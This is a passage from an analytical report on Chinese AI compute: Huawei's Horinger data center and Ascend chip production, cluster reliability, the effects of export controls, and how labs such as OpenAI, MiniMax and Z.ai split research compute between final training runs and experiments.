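Meituan split its training in six ways, including a new one for a table of 135 billion parameters that stores common sequences of tokens. According to Tabbit, the fast links inside the superpods raised training throughput by about 30 percent. Meituan also designed the model to overlap communication with calculation. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of this design, in which a shortcut between layers gives the chips more calculation to do while data travels between the experts.

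### Why interruptions grow with the number of chips

A single slow or failed chip stalls the whole run because the chips work in lockstep, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes pretraining on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, whose operators kept 3 of its 63 servers as spares. The same share of a 50,000-chip cluster would be about 2,400 spare chips.

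Suppose a fault in any given chip, or in the equipment around it, stops the run once in 50,000 hours on average. That is nearly six years, which sounds reliable. But if faults are independent, a cluster of *N* chips stops on average every

*M* = 50,000 ÷ *N* hours

If the software saves the model every *S* hours, each stop destroys *S* ÷ 2 hours of work on average. If restarting takes another *R* hours, the share of time in which the cluster makes lasting progress is approximately

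(*M* − *S* ÷ 2) ÷ (*M* + *R*)

The table assumes that the software saves the model every 30 minutes and that a restart takes 15 minutes.

| Cluster | Average time between stops | Share of time making progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips | 25 hours | 98% |
| 10,000 chips | 5 hours | 90% |
| 50,000 chips | 1 hour | 60% |
| 50,000 chips, 70% fewer faults | 3.3 hours | 86% |

In this example, a lab that replaces 10,000 fast chips with 50,000 chips one-fifth as fast gets only two-thirds as much work done, even though both clusters have the same total theoretical speed. The fault rate is only illustrative, but the larger cluster would get less done at any rate.

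The last row shows why Meituan worked so hard on reliability. According to 杨, the company reported that it had cut its daily failure rate by more than 70 percent by recovering automatically and letting the run continue on a larger or smaller number of chips. In the example, such a cut makes the run 1.4 times as fast. Meituan's gain is unknown because it has not published the rate it started from. It also built checks for hardware errors that change a number without stopping the run. Such an error can waste far more work than a crash, because a lab that discovers it days later may have to discard all the training done since the error.

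### A run the size of Kimi K3

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also used their model to estimate how long a larger run, that of Kimi K3, would take on newer Huawei chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so they assumed LongCat's 35 trillion tokens and estimated that the run took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The plain formula gives 2.2 × 10^25.

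Their model's central estimate is that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and lost time. The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about 5 days. No lab has carried out either run.

The 49-day figure for the Ascends is consistent with a chip that has a 16-bit peak of 500 trillion FLOP/s, runs at 30 percent utilization and makes training progress 75 percent of the time. The 5-day figure for the GB300s is more optimistic, because it requires them to average about 44 percent of their 16-bit peak over the whole run, including interruptions. At 40 percent utilization and with progress 90 percent of the time, the GB300s would need six or seven days, and the Ascends would take seven or eight times as long instead of ten.

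By the same model, a lab with 27,000 Ascends would need 90 days, and a lab that wanted to finish in 30 days would need 81,000. These figures assume that training time falls in proportion to cluster size. Larger clusters have more interruptions, so 81,000 is probably too low.

A final training run of 49 days instead of 5 would not by itself put a lab far behind, if Huawei could supply the chips. But Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If it uses a fifth, the whole program would take 245 days on the 50,000 Ascends, or 25 days on the GB300s. They estimate that a mostly domestic program of this size would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, and that the lab would probably have to design the model around the limits of Huawei's memory, network and software.

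## Huawei's Horinger data center: power, networking and cluster size

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, seems to have more than twice as many chips as the little over 50,000 that Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the site has about 7 percent of the compute of the largest AI data center in the world and is probably one of the largest in China.

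### From cooling towers to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and used the type, size and number of each building's cooling units to estimate how much heat it could remove. This gave them each building's IT power capacity, the electrical power that can reach its computing equipment.

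The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for AI servers. The four remaining buildings have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three showed signs of operation, such as colored ghosts around the cooling fans, which indicate that the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to open by December 2026.

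The racks are not full, however. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, uses a reported occupancy of about 76 percent for the area, which reduces the 286 megawatts to 216. The three working buildings account for 170 megawatts of that.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
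| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. On that assumption, the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They counted a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, which gave a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they noted that Horinger would hold about 11 percent of all 910Cs, which makes the estimate plausible but doesn't confirm it.

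The 0.76 ratio compares 16-bit speeds. The 910C does not support FP8, so for a lab that trains in FP8, the same chips would be equal to only about 40,000 H100s.

### Compute per megawatt

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times Horinger's compute, or 1.13 million H100-equivalents, according to Cottier and Bye. Given the range for Horinger, the true ratio could be from 8 to 31. Colossus 2 is still growing, and by November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, 18 times Horinger's central estimate.

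Epoch AI's ranking of the largest data centers listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026. For comparison, SemiAnalysis estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 150 MW | 670 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,130,000 | 946 MW | 1,200 |

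Colossus 2 gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt and uses 5.6 times as much power, which together give it 14 times as much compute. Its per-megawatt figure combines estimates from slightly different dates, but it is close to what the power ratings of Nvidia's Blackwell servers imply. Horinger gets less compute per megawatt than even a cluster of H100s, a chip from 2022.

Most of the difference in efficiency comes from the 910C's older, 7-nanometer manufacturing process, which produces larger transistors that need more energy for each operation. At Horinger, each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network.

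Colossus 2 would finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days if it reached 40 percent utilization and made progress 90 percent of the time. Horinger would take 21 months, given the 30 percent utilization and 75 percent of time making progress assumed earlier for Ascend clusters. Both estimates assume that one lab uses the whole site, but several companies share Colossus 2, and Horinger probably has many users too.

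Horinger is also about two years behind the world's largest site in size. The largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. If Horinger has 141,000 in early 2028, it will be about three years behind.

### What cheap electricity can replace

China has plenty of electricity to run inefficient chips. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). At Horinger's efficiency, a site as large as Colossus 2 would need about 2,400 megawatts, or 0.2 percent of China's average output.

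The extra electricity also costs little compared with the site itself. Electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At that price, powering Horinger's computing equipment would cost about $83 million a year, compared with $33 million if it were as efficient as Colossus 2. The difference of $50 million a year is less than 1 percent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost.

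But a site the size of Colossus 2 would also need about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) likewise wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that China was short of silicon rather than power. Cheap electricity makes up for the chips' inefficiency but not for their shortage. It also helps less when a lab is limited to an existing building's power supply, since 100 megawatts supports 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and 120,000 at that of Colossus 2.

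China's electricity could still narrow the gap if American companies had chips they couldn't power. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. So far, though, the largest American sites have grown rapidly, which suggests that grid delays have not held back the best-supplied companies very much.

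### Many weak chips in one domain

Because its chips are weak, Huawei connects more of them with very fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910C chips in one scale-up domain, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The system fills 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 chips each and four hold switches.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
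| 16-bit speed, petaFLOP/s | 300 | about 180 |
| Memory | 49 TB | about 14 TB |
| Link speed per chip, each direction | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Optical modules | 6,912 | none for links inside the rack |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

Each 910C is about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but a CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system, so it is faster overall. During training, a model the size of LongCat-2.0, which needs 25.6 TB of memory, fits in one CloudMatrix with room for intermediate results, so traffic between experts can stay on fast links. On Nvidia's system, the model would need at least two racks.

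The drawbacks are higher power use and greater complexity. By the table's figures, a 910C with its share of the system draws 72 percent as much power as an Nvidia chip but runs at a third of the speed. Patel and colleagues calculate that the CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power per FLOP, nearly the same ratio as between Horinger and Colossus 2.

Copper cables can carry fast signals only a few meters, which is enough within Nvidia's single rack. Huawei's chips are spread over 16 racks, so their data has to travel as light through optical fibers, with an optical module at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The CloudMatrix needs 18 of these modules per chip. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system that would have connected 256 H100s. According to Patel and colleagues, it never went into production because the optical modules and the two layers of switches made it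 too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

The CloudMatrix has a non-blocking network, so all its chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, does without one in order to connect 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's figure of about 1 terabyte per second per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into this network. Data for a distant chip may then have to pass through congested links with lower bandwidth.

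How much a large domain helps therefore depends on whether the software can keep the heaviest traffic local. There is little public evidence on how well it does this during training. Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) is about running DeepSeek's finished models. Huawei has not published how much data can cross between the two halves of the SuperPoD, which Epoch AI would need to know to judge the system.

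### Why each added chip helps less

Suppose Huawei could connect as many chips as it liked. The training itself would still limit how many could usefully work on one model.

#### Batch size

More chips can process more text in each step, but larger batches bring diminishing returns. The correction calculated from one batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A larger batch makes this estimate more accurate, and once it is accurate enough, additional text adds little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* describes the trade-off with two formulas:

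*steps = S × (1 + K ÷ B)*

*compute = C × (1 + B ÷ K)*

Here *B* is the batch size, *K* is the critical batch size, *S* is the smallest number of steps that can reach a given loss, and *C* is the smallest amount of compute.

A lab that trains at the critical batch size needs 2*S* steps and 2*C* of compute. If it doubles both its chips and its batch, each step takes the same time but the number of steps falls to 1.5*S*, so training takes three-quarters of the time and uses 1.5 times the compute. With four times the original chips and batch, training takes 62.5 percent of the original time and uses 2.5 times the compute. The critical batch size rises as the loss falls, so adding chips and enlarging the batch saves more time late in training.

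#### Delay across the network

A lab can instead keep its batch size and divide the batch among more chips. DeepSeek-V3's speed and step time imply a batch of about 63 million tokens. Each of its 2,048 chips processed about 31,000 tokens in a 20-second step. With 100,000 equally fast chips, each would have 630 tokens and finish its calculations in 0.4 seconds.

The delays don't shrink in the same way. Tokens have to pass through the layers in order, and in a mixture-of-experts model they cross the network twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In a model with 60 such layers, that makes 240 crossings. At 50 microseconds each, they add 12 milliseconds, and eight micro-batches in succession add about 0.1 seconds unless other work fills the gaps. The time for a step is then roughly

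*W ÷ N + D*

where *W* is the total calculation in chip-seconds, *N* the number of chips and *D* the delay. For V3, *W* is about 41,000. If *D* is 0.1 seconds, 100,000 chips spend 80 percent of their time calculating, and 500,000 chips only 45 percent.

If a lab's chips are one-fifth as fast, its *W* is five times as large, so 500,000 of them would do as well as 100,000 fast ones if the delay were the same. The delay would probably be longer, because data would have to pass through more switches to reach that many chips.

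#### More parts per unit of work

Weaker chips also require more equipment to do the same arithmetic. For each petaFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, the CloudMatrix has 1.3 chips and 23 optical modules, while Nvidia's rack has 0.4 chips and no optical modules for its internal links.

If all of Horinger's 910Cs are in CloudMatrix systems, the site has about 1.9 million optical modules. Even if each module lasted an average of 10 million hours (more than a thousand years), one would fail about every five hours. A site like Colossus 2 built from the same systems would have about 26 million modules and, at the same failure rate, one would fail about every 23 minutes. Not every failure would stop a run, because software can reroute data. Patel and colleagues list software that keeps work running through network faults as one of China's strengths.

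### Training across several sites

A lab that can't build one very large cluster could connect several smaller ones. Google did this in 2023, when it trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers.

The links between the sites have to be fast, but optical fiber can carry the traffic. If two sites each hold a copy of a model and process half of every batch, they have to combine their corrections after each step. For a model with 671 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 1.3 terabytes of corrections per step. With a step of 20 seconds, as in DeepSeek's run, the connection would have to carry about 0.5 terabits per second in each direction. With 100,000 chips and steps of 0.4 seconds, it would have to carry 26 terabits per second, which takes one or a few dedicated pairs of optical fibers. A signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cover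 1,000 kilometers, so distance adds little delay if the sites exchange data only once per step.

The sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 26 terabits per second in the example fall to 53 gigabits. In the original tests, DiLoCo produced models as good as those from ordinary training, but they were tiny by current standards. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. *StreamRL*, for example, generated text in one data center and updated the parameters in another.

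Linking distant sites is therefore manageable, but it suits the American shortage, which is of power at any one site, better than the Chinese one. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and Huawei's own at Wuhu. If each has about as much compute as Horinger, the three together have roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Colossus 2. Mainenti (2026), in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, reports that the Wuhu campus should reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

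All the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 add up to only about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Linking sites would help a Chinese lab whose chips are scattered, perhaps a great deal, but it wouldn't add chips to the national total, and American labs can link their sites too.

### Why Huawei can't simply make more chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million and not enough to fill the Colossus 2 data center.

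The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Only a few foreign companies, led by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it in large quantities, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Huawei is stretching the supply, according to Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production.

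| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | memory smuggled in 2026 |

So half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. How much came from each source is uncertain, especially the smuggled share, which Epoch AI inferred from jumps in two distributors' revenue.

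Processor silicon is less scarce but of lower quality. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has enough advanced capacity to supply a large domestic demand for Ascend processors, according to SemiAnalysis. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it uses older machines and exposes some layers several times. This is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

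A designer can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimeters work, the same density of defects leaves

0.7^(*A* ÷ 137)

of the pieces with area *A* in working order. For the 910C's pieces of about 665 square millimeters, that is 18 percent. For the 950's pieces of about 400, it is 35 percent. The 70 percent is only an example, but it shows why Huawei may have moved to smaller pieces when it came to depend on SMIC. TSMC had made many of the 910C's processors, which Huawei obtained through another company despite the controls.

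### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory to grow quickly from a very low base. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025 and should devote 100,000 a month in 2028. Even so, if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

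The reason is that Nvidia's chips improve in the meantime. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of compute it combines with each gigabyte:

| | Nvidia's advantage in memory | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

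By 2028, more memory alone would help Huawei much less. Epoch AI calculated that smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year would cost more than $40 billion and bring Huawei to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

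Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize the forecast as Huawei trailing Nvidia by about four years until 2030, in both chip performance and total production. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei's larger hope is to stack layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It plans to do this for Ascend chips in 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans the same for 2028, with a much denser manufacturing process.

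The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimated that Huawei's compute would equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips. It expected the figure to fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production. These forecasts depend heavily on how fast Nvidia can grow, and delays to its next chips would narrow the gap. But the forecasts would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion for the next two or three years.

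### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Critics of the controls accept that Huawei is behind but argue that the controls will help it catch up. A company that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy Chinese chips, and the money it spends and the experience it gains help make the next generation better. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that customers and developers will become so used to domestic hardware and software that Nvidia could be shut out of the market even if Washington relaxed the rules.

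Several developments support this view. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China is so strong, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). It had also planned to make its chips four times as fast over two generations, but now aims for seven times, partly by redesigning them for numbers with fewer bits. Other Chinese companies are building large systems too. The supercomputer maker Sugon has the Sugon 8000, with 100,000 accelerator cards. The number of cards is a poor measure of the system's speed, but if each were as fast as a 910C, it would be about as large as Horinger.

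Chinese companies are also investing in chip-stacking machines, many of which the controls don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such equipment, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

Chinese chips have been catching up in memory bandwidth, which supports the critics, but the gap remains large. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI found that the bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with about 13 percent for other chips. Nvidia's B200 still had nearly twice the bandwidth of the 910C, and at those rates a twofold gap would take more than seven years to close. Most of the growth in Chinese chips' bandwidth also came before the controls or relied on foreign memory.

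The argument may be strongest for software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading labs used it heavily and reported problems. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, and may share more details of their models because they already publish so much. It thinks this process is still at an early stage, since Chinese labs choose Nvidia when they can.

Critics treat the controls as one policy, which weakens their argument. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while the limits on memory and lithography machines restrict what it can make for them. A manufacturer that already sells everything it produces gains little from more customers, at least until new factories open. Some of the investment would probably have happened anyway, since Beijing itself held back the H20 and H200.

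The critics could still be right in the longer term. The extra revenue and experience will matter more if Huawei can stack large AI processors without too many defects, and once Chinese memory is plentiful, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before the end of the decade. Huawei's first stacked chips are phone processors, which are small and use little power, so they won't show whether it can stack large AI processors reliably.

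## Research budgets at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax: how less compute means fewer experiments

A lab that can't get enough chips from Nvidia or Huawei may still manage one large training run, but it will find it harder to avoid cutting experiments, because experiments and other preparatory work use most of labs' research and development (R&D) compute.

### How three labs divided their spending

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the American lab OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Both Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Final training runs here include the pretraining and post-training of released models.

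| Lab | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else. These budgets don't isolate the effect of the chip controls, because both Chinese companies also had far less money than OpenAI.

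The Chinese companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They used the H800's peak speed for most models, 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimated cost of the same run is 4.7 times as high at 15 percent utilization and $3 per chip-hour as at 35 percent and $1.50. Because a lab pays for a model months before releasing it, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

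MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This lower estimate is probably too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

The totals are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI's breakdown of the companies' accounts puts MiniMax's total at $142 million for only the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for four quarters. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave $33 million for the previous six months. If the totals in the table are too low, final runs took an even smaller share.

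A correction in the opposite direction is that experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because chips wait between jobs and jobs fail. If experiments reach half the utilization of final runs, a final run that accounts for 10 percent of spending does 18 percent of the arithmetic. For MiniMax, the final run's share would rise from 23 percent of spending to 37 percent of arithmetic, still a minority.

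### What the other runs are for

In the simplest experiments, researchers train a small model with and without a change, for example to the architecture or the way the software updates the parameters, and keep the change if it helps. They also have to test changes together, because the gains may not multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of well-known improvements one at a time and then combined. The combined improvements reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 7.9, compared with the factor of 21.7 they got by multiplying the individual gains.

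The number of runs needed to test data mixtures grows quickly. A lab that wants to try every combination of three weights for each of four kinds of text needs up to 81 runs.

Scaling studies try to predict a large run from small ones. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* did this in 2020 and recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models rather than more text. Later research found this advice wrong. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error to small test models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a training setting that stayed the same at every size. The faulty rule worked about as well as the correct one in the range tested in 2020, and the difference appeared only in larger runs. They estimate that the correct rule gave a 3.7-fold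 gain at 2023 compute levels, though nobody knows how many labs had followed the faulty one.

Other trials reduce the risk that the final run will fail. DeepSeek, for example, tested 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models before using it to train V3. Some large runs still produce a model too weak to release.

### A budget of 10^26 FLOP

At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP on H800s costs about $225 million, close to Z.ai's total in the table. Suppose a lab uses a tenth of this compute on its final run. The other 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cover 900 trials of 10^23 FLOP, each enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens. Real trials vary in size, and many are far smaller.

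A lab with a tenth of the budget has 10^25 FLOP. It can use all of that on the same final run, or choose one of the other options below.

| Budget | Final run, FLOP | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 900 of 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^25, same final run | 10^25 | none |
| 10^25, half for the final run | 5 × 10^24 | 50 of 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^25, fewer trials | 10^24 | 90 of 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^25, smaller trials | 10^24 | 900 of 10^22 FLOP |

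If the lab runs 900 smaller trials, each is still 1 percent as large as the final run, so it should predict that run about as well as before. But the final run has a tenth of the compute, so its loss is about 14 percent higher by the scaling law given earlier. The lab also learns less about how its ideas would work in a run of 10^25 FLOP, which it will need to know if it ever gets more chips.

Running fewer trials can widen the gap further. Suppose one trial in 20 yields a change that makes training 3 percent more efficient, and that these gains multiply. The lab with 900 trials finds 45 such changes and becomes 3.8 times as efficient. The lab with 90 trials finds four or five and becomes 1.14 times as efficient. The richer lab has ten times the compute for its final run and uses it 3.3 times as efficiently, so its effective compute is 33 times as large. This probably exaggerates the effect,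 because researchers test their most promising ideas first and gains rarely multiply in full.

### Do new ideas need large experiments?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow the development of better algorithms in rival countries. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one.

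Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are built on, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. One trial of 10^23 FLOP takes 2,500 times as much. Nine of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic, because they speed up a calculation without changing its result. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides the data structures used in training a model among chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

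Barnett then found that limiting researchers to either eight H100s or the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Both limits are far tighter than anything the export controls have imposed on a large Chinese lab.

Barnett's figures include only the experiments that researchers reported in a successful paper. They leave out failed ideas, earlier work, later tests on larger models and anything closed labs don't publish. However, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. The compute used to develop a new innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no arithmetic, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A lab with 20,000 H100s running at 25 percent utilization could perform that much computation in a little over two days. If it had to test 50 such ideas to find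 a good one, it would need almost four months.

Gundlach and colleagues studied how much compute an innovation saves once a lab has it. They define a function *f*(*C*) such that a run with the new method needs only *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) of compute to match a run with the old method and compute *C*. They found that *f* is about the same at every scale for many innovations, but grows with compute for two, the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as they lowered the target loss. They estimate that it was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

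They calculate that the innovations they studied had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. The two whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 percent of this gain in logarithmic terms. They infer that progress in algorithms has helped labs with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. The evidence is thin, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, which meant they had to extrapolate very far, and because most of the result comes from a single change of architecture.

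The Transformer, which appears in both studies, shows why they seem to disagree. Barnett measured how much compute it took to invent, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute it saved in larger training runs. A lab with restricted compute could have invented it but would have gained less from it, because its runs would have been smaller.

A lab that can run only small experiments might also reject a method that works better at scale. Suppose a new method's efficiency relative to the old one, *f*(*C*), grows in proportion to *C*^0.1 and is 0.8 at 10^20 FLOP, where the new method needs 25 percent more compute. At 10^23 FLOP *f* is 1.6, and at 10^25 it is 2.5. Researchers who test the method only at 10^20 FLOP reject it, while those who can run a trial at 10^23 keep it and make their final run at 10^25 FLOP 2.5 times as efficient. A careful scaling study with several small models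 might reveal the trend with less compute, but only if the measurements are precise enough.

#### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab with few chips could hire more people to choose and design its experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They model research effort as

*F* = (*γK*^((*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*))^(*σ* ÷ (*σ* − 1))

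where *K* is research compute, *L* is the researchers' labor and *γ* is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what happens if both have equal weight and a lab loses 90 percent of its compute. The formula has no direct value at 1 or 0, so those rows give its limits.

| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort left | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
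|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of each changed. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each lab could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero.

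The two results differ because a FLOP became much cheaper over those years while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like replacing people with chips if compute is priced per FLOP, but like paying more for something people can't replace if it is priced per experiment.

The data are too limited to show which of these readings is correct. There are only 27 observations, and the labs did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. Wu and Denain later found that labs divide their R&D compute in quite different ways. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still described experiment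 compute as a possible bottleneck that its model did not cover.

As AI systems do more of the research, a restricted lab also has a harder time replacing compute with labor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, each AI researcher is a running copy of an AI system, so a lab short of chips can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

Together, the studies suggest that a restricted lab can still find new ideas but has more trouble learning which ones will work in a large training run. Barnett's conclusion about export controls holds best for finding new ideas.

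### The leaked DeepSeek call

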